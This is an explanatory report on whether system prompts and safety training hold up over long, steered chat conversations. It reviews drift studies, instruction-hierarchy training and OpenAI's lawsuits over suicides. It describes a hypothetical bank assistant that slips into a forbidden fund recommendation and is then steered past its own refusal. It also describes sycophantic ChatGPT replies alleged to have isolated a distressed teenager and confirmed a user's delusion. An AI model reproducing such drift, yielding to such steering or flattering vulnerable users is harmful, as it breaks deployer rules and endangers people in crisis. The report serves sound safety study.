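# Can system prompts and safety fine-tuning hold up in long, steered conversations with chat models?

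## What stays fixed and what changes in a conversation

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a large language model (a program that predicts text) that its developer has trained further to answer messages in a conversation. Companies use chat models as tutors, shop assistants, companions and help desks, and each use comes with limits on what the model may write. The two main measures for keeping a model within those limits are the system prompt and safety fine-tuning. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the deployer (the company running the service) places before the conversation. Safety fine-tuning is a stage after the main training (pretraining) in which the model is trained to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Both are in place before the user's first message and normally stay the same throughout the conversation.

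The conversation itself does change, and it can run to hundreds of messages and move far from where it began. A user may steer it toward dark subjects deliberately or because they are in distress. How a chat model produces a reply partly determines whether the instructions and training it received before the conversation still govern its behavior a hundred messages later.

### How the model produces each reply

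A chat model keeps no memory between messages. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, explains that by default the application sends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise describes each request as independent and stateless. It can store the conversation for the developer, but it still bills all the earlier text as input each time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

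All the text that a model reads before it writes its next reply is the context: the system prompt, the earlier messages and the latest one. A turn is one message by either side, and a round is a user's message plus the reply to it. Write *s* for the system prompt, *q* for the user's messages and *a* for the model's replies. In round *t* the model draws its reply from

$$P(a_t \mid s, q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, q_t)$$

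which is the probability of each possible reply given everything to the right of the bar. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not appear in the expression because they determine *P* itself. They stay the same from round to round, and so does *s*. The rest grows by two messages a round, and half of those messages are the model's own. A slip in the third reply becomes part of the input to the fourth.

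The history can even include replies that the model never produced, because OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers submit "assistant" messages themselves. The application puts together a document, and the model continues it.

The model also generates its reply by sampling one token at a time from a probability distribution, so the same context can yield an acceptable reply on one occasion and a bad one on the next. A fixed measure, such as a system prompt or safety fine-tuning, works by making bad replies unlikely. To check whether it is weakening, researchers often compare distributions instead of single replies. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, then average these logarithms, weighted by the first distribution.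 KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

*Drift No More?* (2025) applies this measure to conversations. It gives a tested model and a reference model the same growing conversation history and computes the divergence between their token probabilities at every turn. A score of zero means that the two models' probabilities match, so if both models drift in the same way, the score is still zero.

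A model does not always receive the full history of a long conversation. The context window, the most text a model can take in and produce in one request, now reaches a million tokens on many Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Anthropic offers developers a service that summarises the earlier parts of a conversation so that it can continue past the limit. ChatGPT shortens conversations that are too long, prioritising the newest and most relevant material. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, notes that the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

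### What the two fixed measures do

Deployers use system prompts to set a persona, an output format, background facts and rules. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected real prompts from two public platforms for custom assistants and found an average of 5.1 guardrails in each, counting only rules that a grader can mark as kept or broken. Models have trouble following several rules at once, even without a long conversation. In a stress test built on a text-adventure game, the models they tried (GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 among them) could follow a few guardrails fairly well, but the pass rate fell towards zero as the number of guardrails rose to twenty, even though nobody was attacking the models. A rule broken late in a conversation is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the conversation's length caused the failure.

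The system prompt is text in the context, like the user's messages, and it takes precedence over them only because the model was trained to treat it that way. Mu and colleagues compare this to privilege in computing, but note that no one programs the precedence in, so it can fail by accident or under attack.

OpenAI says its models should rank the company's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. (OpenAI reserves the word "system" for messages it adds itself, so the deployer's instructions, which this report calls the system prompt, go in as "developer" messages.) The model's own earlier replies have no authority and should not affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles. This is a target for training, and OpenAI states that its production models do not fully meet it. The earlier replies also remain in the context, so they still influence the next reply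 even though they have no authority.

By default, the system prompt stays the same throughout a conversation, but it doesn't have to. On Anthropic's recent models, developers can add a system message partway through, with the same authority as the opening one.

Safety fine-tuning acts on the weights, and so it comes along into every conversation whatever the deployer has written. It usually begins with supervised examples. Developers collect prompts paired with the replies they want, ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals, and adjust the weights θ to make those replies more probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises:

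$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the wanted reply of *n* tokens, and π is the probability that the model gives to each token, given the ones before it. The loss falls as the wanted reply becomes more likely. Citing a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, the paper reports that a training set with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. That 95% is a share of single prompts, so it doesn't give the failure rate for a conversation of fifty rounds.

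Reinforcement learning from preferences usually follows. In the procedure that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made standard, people compare replies, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements as a single score, and the chat model then trains to produce replies that score well. Left to itself this process goes too far, because the chat model finds replies that please the reward model without being any good. The method therefore subtracts a penalty in proportion to the KL divergence from the model as it stood after the supervised stage, roughly

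$$\text{reward} - \beta \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model near its starting point.

The two training stages remain, but their content has changed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervised stage for GPT-5 that teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a restricted high-level answer, and a refusal that points to alternatives. In the reinforcement stage, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A very helpful reply (0.9) that seriously violates the policy (0) gets a reward of 0, while a safe reply (1) that is moderately helpful (0.5) gets 0.5. This rewards the model for offering whatever useful help it still can within the policy.

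The two fixed measures, system prompts and safety fine-tuning, overlap because developers can train the effect of a prompt into a model's weights. *Llama 2* (2023) describes this technique, called context distillation. Developers put a safety instruction before a prompt, record the safer reply, then train the model to give that reply without the instruction. Yuan and colleagues do much the same with the text of OpenAI's content policy, which they include when a model generates the training examples and then leave out of the examples.

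### A bank's assistant over ten turns

A hypothetical bank runs a chat assistant with a 200-token system prompt. The assistant should explain accounts, funds and fees, but it must never recommend a particular investment.

A customer asks how a savings account differs from a bond fund, and the assistant explains (turns 1 and 2). She mentions money she will not need for five years, and the assistant describes in general terms how people weigh risk against time (turns 3 and 4). Then she asks what the bank's three funds charge. The assistant lists the fees correctly and adds, in a friendly closing line, that the index fund would be a sensible choice for her given her five years.

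That sixth turn breaks the rule, even though the customer had asked about fees and was not trying to get advice. This is drift, in which a model moves away from its instructed or trained behaviour over a conversation without anyone intending it.

At turn 7 she asks outright which fund to buy, and at turn 8 the assistant declines, as the prompt requires. At turn 9 she drops the request for a recommendation and asks the assistant only to confirm that it has understood her situation and that its earlier remark still applies. At turn 10 the assistant confirms both and names the index fund. She is steering the model, which means deliberately choosing successive messages to move it towards behaviour it would refuse if asked outright, as it did at turn 8.

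The weights and the prompt were the same at turn 10 as at turn 2, but the conversation history now included a recommendation from the assistant. Under the ranking in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, that recommendation has no authority, so a model that fully followed the spec would have disregarded it and declined again.

Steering differs from drift in the user's intent, which is not always clear from a transcript. A customer who had forgotten the refusal might have typed turn 9 word for word. The two still need different tests. To measure drift, a researcher needs ordinary conversations and a count of how often they go wrong. Testing for steering requires people or programs that adapt to each refusal, so the result depends on how skilled they are and how long they keep trying.

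Safety fine-tuning does little directly to enforce the bank's rule against naming an index fund, because naming one is harmless in most settings and only this deployer forbids it. The nearest examples in the *Model Spec* are single exchanges, one with a shop's agent that should keep the conversation on its own products and one with a car-sales bot whose user demands a car for one dollar. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says such examples are deliberately short, to isolate a distinction, and do not try to simulate a realistic conversation.

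### The prompt's share of the context

The bank's 200-token system prompt makes up half of a 400-token context and 0.5% of a 40,000-token one. If each round adds 400 tokens, a conversation reaches 40,000 tokens in about a hundred rounds. In a full window of a million tokens, the prompt's share would be 0.02%.

When a conversation grows from 400 tokens to 40,000, the system prompt's share of the text falls a hundredfold, but its influence does not necessarily fall by as much. An instruction to answer in French takes only a few tokens and can affect every word of a long reply, and training gives the system prompt a priority that does not depend on its length. The model's attention does not simply track the prompt's share of the text either. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the Llama 2 model it examined,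 attention to the system prompt stayed almost level within a turn and dropped between turns. If attention had been spread evenly across the text, it would have declined smoothly as the conversation grew.

Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. Only experiments can determine how much of that loss applies to the system prompt.

### Three meanings of "hold up"

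People who disagree about whether a safeguard holds up are often applying different standards.

In the strictest sense, system prompts and safety fine-tuning hold up only if no possible conversation gets a prohibited reply. Testing cannot establish this because there are far too many possible conversations to try, and training cannot guarantee it either. OpenAI writes that training "can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors" and that some cases only show up at scale.

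A looser standard sets a rate, for example fewer than one failure in 10,000 conversations. It needs a stated population of conversations, since bored teenagers and careful pensioners will produce different rates. It also needs a unit. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of breaking the bank's rule, independently of the others. Over fifty replies the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. A safeguard that looks excellent per message can look poor per conversation. Independence is a generous assumption here, too, because a breach stays in the context and may make the next one likelier. (Published attack success rates need the same care, as some count messages, some conversations and some the attacker's goals.)

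The remaining standard, which comes from security engineering, allows a safeguard to fail, but only after the attacker has used a stated amount of money, time or skill. Suppose the bank decides that requiring ten hours of skilled work would deter anyone trying to get its assistant to recommend a fund, and testers find that no one succeeds in under forty. The safeguard meets this standard but fails the never-fails standard, because someone got the recommendation at hour forty. A headline saying that the assistant "was broken" would therefore be true but would tell the bank very little.

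An assistant can also have a low failure rate and still be easy to attack. If one odd phrase defeated the assistant every time but hardly any customer typed that phrase, the failure rate would be tiny until the phrase spread, even though an attack would take almost no effort. An estimate of that effort must therefore specify whether it covers the first breach or every breach, since the second attacker may only need to copy the first.

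The effort an attack takes also can't serve as the standard when there is no attacker. Neither the customer who received an unrequested recommendation at turn 6 nor a person in distress whose conversation slowly goes wrong is trying to make the model fail. For them the standard has to be the rate of bad replies, and how low it must be depends on how much harm one bad reply can do.

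## How system prompts weaken when nobody attacks them

Repeatedly asking an assistant whether it remembers its instructions reminds it of them, so researchers need another way to measure drift. Li and colleagues found one in 2024 and made the first measurement of how well models keep to a system prompt over a whole conversation. They tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since replaced.

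### Two chatbots and a probe question

Li and colleagues have two copies of the same model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy plays the user and opens with a stock question, for instance about celebrity culture, and the other is the model under test. After eight rounds, the researchers go back to each round, replace the user's message with a fixed probe question and have the tested model answer again. They score the new answer and discard it, so the probe never becomes part of the conversation.

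A short program scores each answer from 0 to 1. If the system prompt is "Always reply in French", the probe asks what the model does as a tourist in London, and a language-detection library returns the probability that the answer is in French. The 100 system prompts fall into five kinds: languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. Some probes deliberately make the prompt harder to follow, such as by asking a model told to be joyful to describe its most disappointing experience.

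Over 200 conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B, the average score fell as the rounds went by. A second test used the partner's probe question and scored the answers against the partner's system prompt. The tested model increasingly followed that prompt, although it had never seen it, only the messages the partner wrote under it. GPT-3.5 kept to its own prompt better than Llama 2 but still lost 10%.

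The researchers reran the test with a partner that had no system prompt and concluded that the original partner's odd instructions did not explain the drift.

### Where the attention goes

Their proposed cause lies in how the model reads its context. Before it picks the next token, each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, and they set how much each earlier token contributes to the head's output. Write α with the subscripts *t*, *i* for the weight on token *i* when the context is *t* tokens long. If the system prompt takes up the first |*s*| tokens, its share of the attention is

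$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

This is the share that stayed almost level within each turn of the Llama 2 conversations and dropped between turns.

Li and colleagues explain the steps geometrically. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The system prompt's vectors point in roughly similar directions, so they lie in a narrow cone. When the model writes, it builds each new vector by adding earlier ones with positive weights, so the result stays close to the cone. A user's message adds vectors from outside the cone, which has to widen to include them, and the system prompt then fills a smaller part of it.

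They prove this for a simplified transformer (the type of network behind chat models), and the proof explains why the pattern occurs better than it explains how large it is. In the extreme case, where user tokens point in random directions, roughly 4*D* tokens almost certainly widen the cone to the whole space, where *D* is the number of dimensions. Llama 2 70B has 8,192 dimensions, so this would take about 33,000 tokens, which is eight times as much text as the model could process at once and therefore more than any real conversation with it could reach.

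If the prompt gets too little attention, one remedy is to increase its share. Li and colleagues' method, split-softmax, changes the prompt's share of attention from π to π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other weights so that the total is still 1. If the prompt has 10% of the attention and *k* is 0.5, its share rises to about 32%, so each prompt token weighs 3.2 times as much as before and every other token about three quarters as much. The method needs no retraining, but it somewhat reduces the model's general ability, which the researchers measured with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For the same drop in MMLU score, the model followed its prompt at least as well with split-softmax as with two rival methods.

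Li and colleagues claim only that fading attention and drift occur together, and this evidence doesn't show that one causes the other. Their attention curves come from a single head of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, over 12 conversations, while the drift scores come from the 70-billion-parameter model. Both quantities fall as a conversation gets longer, but many other things change with length too. Split-softmax comes closer to a causal test because it alters attention directly, and it does increase obedience. But the extra attention might be making up for a loss that had a different cause.

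The remedy, split-softmax, also brought little improvement when Mu and colleagues tried it on newer Llama models, including in versions that changed only some of the middle layers. In their conclusion, Li and colleagues trace the problem to a deeper cause, which is that developers train models to continue text, or on feedback about single rounds, and then deploy them in open-ended dialogue. If they are right, fading attention may be a symptom of that training.

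### Hours of coding

Eight rounds is a short conversation by current standards. Coding agents, which are chat models that also edit files and run commands, can work through thousands of steps in one session. When the history gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 long sessions from 29 volunteers, mostly software work and a few writing sessions. At chosen points, they copied the session, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and pattern of turns. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a standard assistant. The drift gap is the rating after filler minus the rating after the real session.

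A typical question is "What's your favorite programming language and why?" In a fresh chat, a model will often answer that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging, it may pick Python. The model has departed from the manner it learned in training without breaking any deployer's rule, so the study is indirect evidence about system prompts. It does cover far longer sessions and far more models than the work on Llama 2.

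On one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models from ten organisations moved by at least 0.30 points. Among the models tested at all twelve points in the session, the average gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B, which became slightly more assistant-like, to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Neither a model's developer nor extra reasoning training predicted whether it would drift.

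Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already there at the first of ten checkpoints and then shrank a little, which doesn't fit slow erosion. Length alone can't explain the gap either, because the filler was just as long. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects produced a similar shift, so the particular history mattered less than the presence of real working conversation. The Llama 2 model that picked up its partner's instructions from the partner's messages is a similar case. In both, the text in the context seems to set the manner of what follows.

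Compaction removes most of that text, but across 169 compactions Ding and colleagues found an average change of −0.03 points, well within the ±0.08 they had set beforehand as no real difference.

A reminder of about 78 tokens, made up of two short user messages with scripted replies, brought nearly every model that Ding and colleagues measured close to the top rating. Restating the instruction text worked equally well. The reminder's result is less impressive than it sounds, because the reminder includes the statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences and the probes then ask about its favourites, which comes close to supplying the answer. On four output formats that the reminder had not demonstrated, a placebo exchange with the same structure restored compliance just as well. Ding and colleagues therefore describe the reminder as a general boost to compliance.

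The size of the drift is also uncertain. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the tested model, the average gap over all 57 sessions was 0.165 points, but judges from five model families disagreed on whether the average was above or below zero. They did agree on how the models ranked. Most of the tested models were also reading a transcript that Claude had written, so their own sessions might affect them differently. Some newer models still drifted in an extension from September 2026. Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by less, and GPT-6 hardly at all.

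Some of the damage can be detected without a judge. The team asked models for a single command with no introduction or formatting, the sort of output another program might depend on. The four Anthropic models in this test broke the format more often after the real session than after filler. Several models from other companies kept to the format but wrote far longer answers, in the worst cases at least ten times as long. Newer models often stayed near a perfect score on strict formats.

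### Putting the prompt back

Li and colleagues tried the obvious remedy for a fading system prompt, which is to insert it again before the user's messages. This worked better than split-softmax late in the conversation but worse early on. Repetition also uses up context. If the bank from the earlier example repeated its 200-token prompt before every message and left the copies in place, a conversation of a hundred rounds would grow from 40,000 tokens to about 60,000, and a third of that would be the prompt.

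*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) avoids the build-up by inserting text for one reply at a time and then removing it. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each played a student with ADHD chatting about the school day with a friend, who was played by another model. After every four turns, four judge models rated how strongly the student's latest messages showed each of 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. The aim was a steady score, since the student's condition should not change during a chat.

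The table below covers 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, with 200 per row. The last column shows how much more slowly the score fell than in the untreated conversations, from the eighth turn on.

| Text inserted | Timing | First score | Last score | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | When drift was detected | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
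| Full persona prompt | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona prompt | When drift was detected | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Correction written for the moment | When drift was detected | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without insertions, the student lost most of the assigned symptoms within 14 replies, even with models from 2026. Every insertion slowed the loss, but none stopped it.

Waiting for signs of drift before inserting texts gave no overall advantage over inserting the same texts on a fixed schedule. By the time the score had moved far enough to trigger an insertion, the drift had already happened. Waiting also led to more insertions, typically four or five per conversation compared with three on the fixed schedule.

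The effect of each insertion was short-lived. When the full persona prompt was inserted on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over stretches that contained an insertion and fell by an average of 5.2 over those that did not, though the latter include the steep early drop, which exaggerates the contrast. The inserted text arrived as a user message with a label attributing it to the system. A genuine system message partway through the conversation, which some developers can now send, might have a stronger effect, but the experiment did not include one.

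The tailored corrections look far better than anything else in the table, but part of the 87% may come from coaching on the symptoms being scored. A separate model wrote the corrections after seeing the student's ratings on the same 18 symptoms that the judges later scored, so it could tell the student which behaviours to show more of. Leins and colleagues call this comparison exploratory and want the components tested separately. The experiment also covered only strong and moderate versions of the persona, because earlier work had found hardly any drift in mild ones. A bank's assistant may drift less because its persona is already close to a model's default manner.

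### The pull of the other speaker

The student's friend never mentioned the persona again, and the student drifted back towards an ordinary manner. The direction in which a model drifts seems to depend partly on the model and partly on who is talking to it. Ko and Geiping (2026) studied this in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, using 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. In some debates two copies of the same model argued opposite sides, and in others two different models did.

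Ko and Geiping turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers that captures its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. Debates between copies of the same model began close together and then moved apart, with each model moving toward its own region whatever the topic. They call these regions attractor-like, after the states in which a physical system settles. The regions also appeared when the models had a neutral role instead of a side to defend, and repeated runs reached similar places.

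Their main measure of how distinct the regions are is weaker evidence than they suggest. It divides the average squared distance between one model's end points and its nearest neighbour's by the spread of the model's own end points, and they treat any value above 1 as separation. But this distance already includes the spread of both groups, so the ratio always exceeds 1. Two groups with equal spread that lie exactly on top of each other would score 2. The eight reported values run from 1.50 to 4.08, and half are below 2. The plots of the conversations and the repeated runs are better evidence.

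When different models met, each moved towards the other's region. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily drawn towards its partners. Ko and Geiping recount a more extreme case reported by Anthropic, in which over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to something close to wordless symbols. Related work looks for drift inside the network, along a direction called the Assistant Axis. None of this drift breaks a rule, but it suggests that long conversations move in a direction of their own, which a system prompt may have to counteract.

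Very little of the evidence so far comes from ordinary chat, where a person types to a help desk or a companion chatbot. The Llama 2 tests, the conversation with the simulated student with ADHD, and the debates all involve models talking to models, although the student's conversation imitates everyday talk. The coding sessions involve real people, but they are using the model as a tool for work. Two models can reinforce each other's habits, which a person talking to a model may not do.

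A human customer also tends to keep returning to the task, which may steady the assistant. Leins and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their scores kept falling while *Drift No More?*, the earlier work that compared token probabilities turn by turn, found that divergence levelled off. In task-based conversations, the user's requests keep reminding the assistant of the goal.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

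Repeating the prompt affects only one conversation at a time. Developers also try to strengthen the prompt for all conversations by training models to follow a ranking of instructions like OpenAI's. Such a ranking is usually called an instruction hierarchy, an idea Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which presents a set of training tasks, gives a simple example in which the system message forbids revealing a PIN, so the model should refuse when the user asks for it.

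According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), Wallace and colleagues generated examples where lower-ranked instructions agreed or clashed with higher-ranked ones, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore the ones that clashed. The newer training set uses reinforcement learning. An attacking model keeps revising its message to the model in training, and a program checks whether that model still followed the higher-ranked instruction. The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a failure shows a problem with how the model ranks instructions rather than a lack of skill.

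*IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes ranking instructions from following them over a long stretch. For example, a model that should write in French might answer a question about London in English, even though nobody told it to use English and it had no conflict to resolve. Kariyappa and Suh (2026) sort failures by whether the model failed to identify an instruction, to decide which instruction takes priority, or to carry it out. Training on conflicts most directly targets the second kind of failure, but drift without an attacker often looks more like the first or third.

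Training can still help with both. Mu and colleagues took 1,850 real system prompts from public platforms and had a model write about ten user messages for each, half consistent with the prompt and half conflicting with it. They first trained open models on good replies, then used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model a better and a worse reply to the same message and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. The worse replies came from a weaker model that often ignored its system prompt.

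The distraction tests filled the context with 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of unrelated tasks, such as translation, then checked whether the model still obeyed its system prompt. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed 61.9% of these tests as Meta released it. It passed only 29.2% after training on good replies alone, but 81.0% after a second stage that also showed it bad replies. This model evidently needed both kinds of example. On handwritten tests without the distracting examples, the two stages together raised its pass rate from 47.3% to 66.9%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, passed 81.5% of the distraction tests without this extra training.

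The distracting worked examples also did more harm when spread over several turns than similar material did in one long message. The harm grew with the number of examples only when they were spread out. This held even for the model that had gone through both training stages, so training raised its scores without removing the effect of a longer conversation. The training data may be part of the reason, since only 20,000 of the roughly 151,000 examples in the main mixture, all from one source, contained more than one round.

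*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into its goal and the constraints on it, and points out that existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contain no cases in which two goals conflict. Adding such cases made two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it, better at following the instruction hierarchy on realistic tasks absent from their training. The paper recommends including these cases even though users may rarely produce such conflicts.

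Simpler methods have worked less well. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), performance on an earlier benchmark drops sharply when instructions conflict, and stating the ranking in the prompt helps little. Boosting attention to instructions helps models follow them but doesn't guarantee that they follow the higher-ranked one in a conflict. The ranking is also coarse. Models learn fewer than five levels of authority, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), and a hundred friendly messages from a customer all have the same level. If the style of those messages is what shifts the model, they may contain no instruction for it to rank.

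### Forgetting the prompt or losing the thread

Models may get worse at everything as a conversation goes on, including following the system prompt. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Philippe Laban and colleagues, gives the main reason to suspect this. They split complete instructions for ordinary tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. The models did slightly worse in their better attempts (a measure of aptitude), but the gap between their better and worse attempts (a measure of unreliability) grew a great deal.

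People don't normally give instructions one piece at a time, so the researchers tested how much this mattered. They made seven versions of each of 31 instructions, split into two to eight pieces. Both models tested lost track of the user's own request even when it was split into only two pieces, so this happened without a long conversation or a distant system prompt.

Some apparent instruction drift could be this same unreliability. A score for speaking French can't go above 1, so if a model starts near 1 and becomes erratic, its average will fall even if the system prompt has no special weakness. This could explain the Llama 2 results.

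The ADHD experiment is much harder to explain this way. The student's score began at 27.5, near the middle of the scale, where erratic behaviour would raise it about as often as lower it, but it fell to 7.6. The scores in different conversations also became slightly more alike (their standard deviation fell from 7.7 to 6.4, though scores so near zero have less room to vary). The models were moving in one direction, away from the persona. Ding and colleagues also found selective changes in the coding sessions. Answers to plainly factual questions hardly changed on nearly all models, while answers about the model's relationship with the user and about itself as a programmer changed most.

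A cleaner test would measure both obedience to the system prompt and some unrelated ability at every turn of the same conversations. Li and colleagues could have run one, since they asked MMLU questions in the middle of their dialogues, but they did so only at the fourth turn and only to compare how much their remedies hurt performance. The result of such a test would affect what a deployer should do. Repeating the prompt can restore an instruction whose influence has faded, and in the ADHD experiment it slowed the decline by roughly a third, but it can't do much for a model that has lost track of the whole conversation.

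## Long conversations with people in distress

A chat model can also move away from its trained behaviour because of what the user is going through. Someone who is suicidal, deluded or dependent on a chatbot for company can, without trying to defeat a safeguard, draw the conversation towards subjects where the model's habitual friendliness does harm. If she writes that nobody understands her and the model agrees, the agreement stays in the context and the next reply builds on it, so the user and the model reinforce each other. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

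In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, a person who first mentions suicide gets a hotline number, but after many messages over a long period might get an answer that goes against the safeguards.

OpenAI wrote in a post that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. The model's weights stay fixed, so the training would have less effect on later replies. The post gave no failure rate and no number of messages at which the problem begins. It also described a failure that need not depend on length, in which a separate screening program underestimated the severity of some content and let it through.

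### What the lawsuits allege

OpenAI published that statement in the same month that Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny*, he started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, came to confide in it and died by suicide the following year. In one message he called ChatGPT his only friend, except perhaps for a brother who knew only what Adam showed him. In the part of the reply quoted in court records, ChatGPT told him that his brother had met only the version of him he let people see, while it had seen everything and was still his friend. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach".

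OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company, in its court filing, blames misuse of the product and cites Adam's statement to ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11. OpenAI also argues that the family quotes selectively from the chats. The logs cited in the filing are under seal, so outsiders can't check whether the replies got worse as the conversations went on or were bad from the start.

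Another lawsuit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case because the mother's estate had already sued in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He decided only that the two suits differ enough to proceed at the same time, and he made no finding about what ChatGPT did.

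Lawyers filed three more suits in October 2026. Two allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The third concerns the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His family alleges that ChatGPT brought up dark philosophical ideas unprompted after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, rather than slowly giving way to him. His father counted the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three sessions.

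On 1 December 2026, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. The families say that ChatGPT is a defective product, while OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability. The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general had also sued on 14 October.

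Even complete logs might not show what caused a death. City AM's *ChatGPT* and OpenAI both raise the possibility that people already in crisis turn to chatbots, so months of chatting before a suicide don't prove that the chatting caused it. The logs could be more useful for judging whether the safeguards weakened, because that means comparing early replies with late ones.

### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users, or 150,000 of every 100 million, have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change considerably.

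OpenAI published these estimates with tests of an updated GPT-5, and it reported further gains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). The table shows the main results on suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Source of the conversations | Length | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test, October 2025 | More than 1,000 cases chosen to be hard | Not stated | Automated grader | 91% of replies acceptable, up from 77% in August |
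| Clinicians' review, October 2025 | Hard cases, 630 replies | Not stated | Psychiatrists and psychologists | 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
| Long conversations, October 2025 | Based on real-world scenarios, chosen as likely to fail | "Long", with no number | Not stated | "Over 95% reliability" |
| Long conversations, May 2026 | Designed to resemble high-risk situations | "Long", with no number | Not stated | Safe responses improved by 50% |

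The 95% figure is the most relevant to long conversations, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it is a share of replies or of whole conversations. If it is a share of replies, and each reply has an independent 5% chance of failing, a conversation with 20 replies has a 64% chance of at least one failure. If it is a share of conversations, that chance is 5%. Both estimates would apply only to a test set chosen for its difficulty, and OpenAI says error rates on its hard tests don't represent ordinary use.

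The 50% improvement reported in May 2026 is just as hard to interpret without a starting rate. It could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. A 50% rise from 95% would exceed 100%, so OpenAI must have used a harder test than in October or counted the improvement differently. For conversations in which the user might harm someone else, the reported improvement was only 16%.

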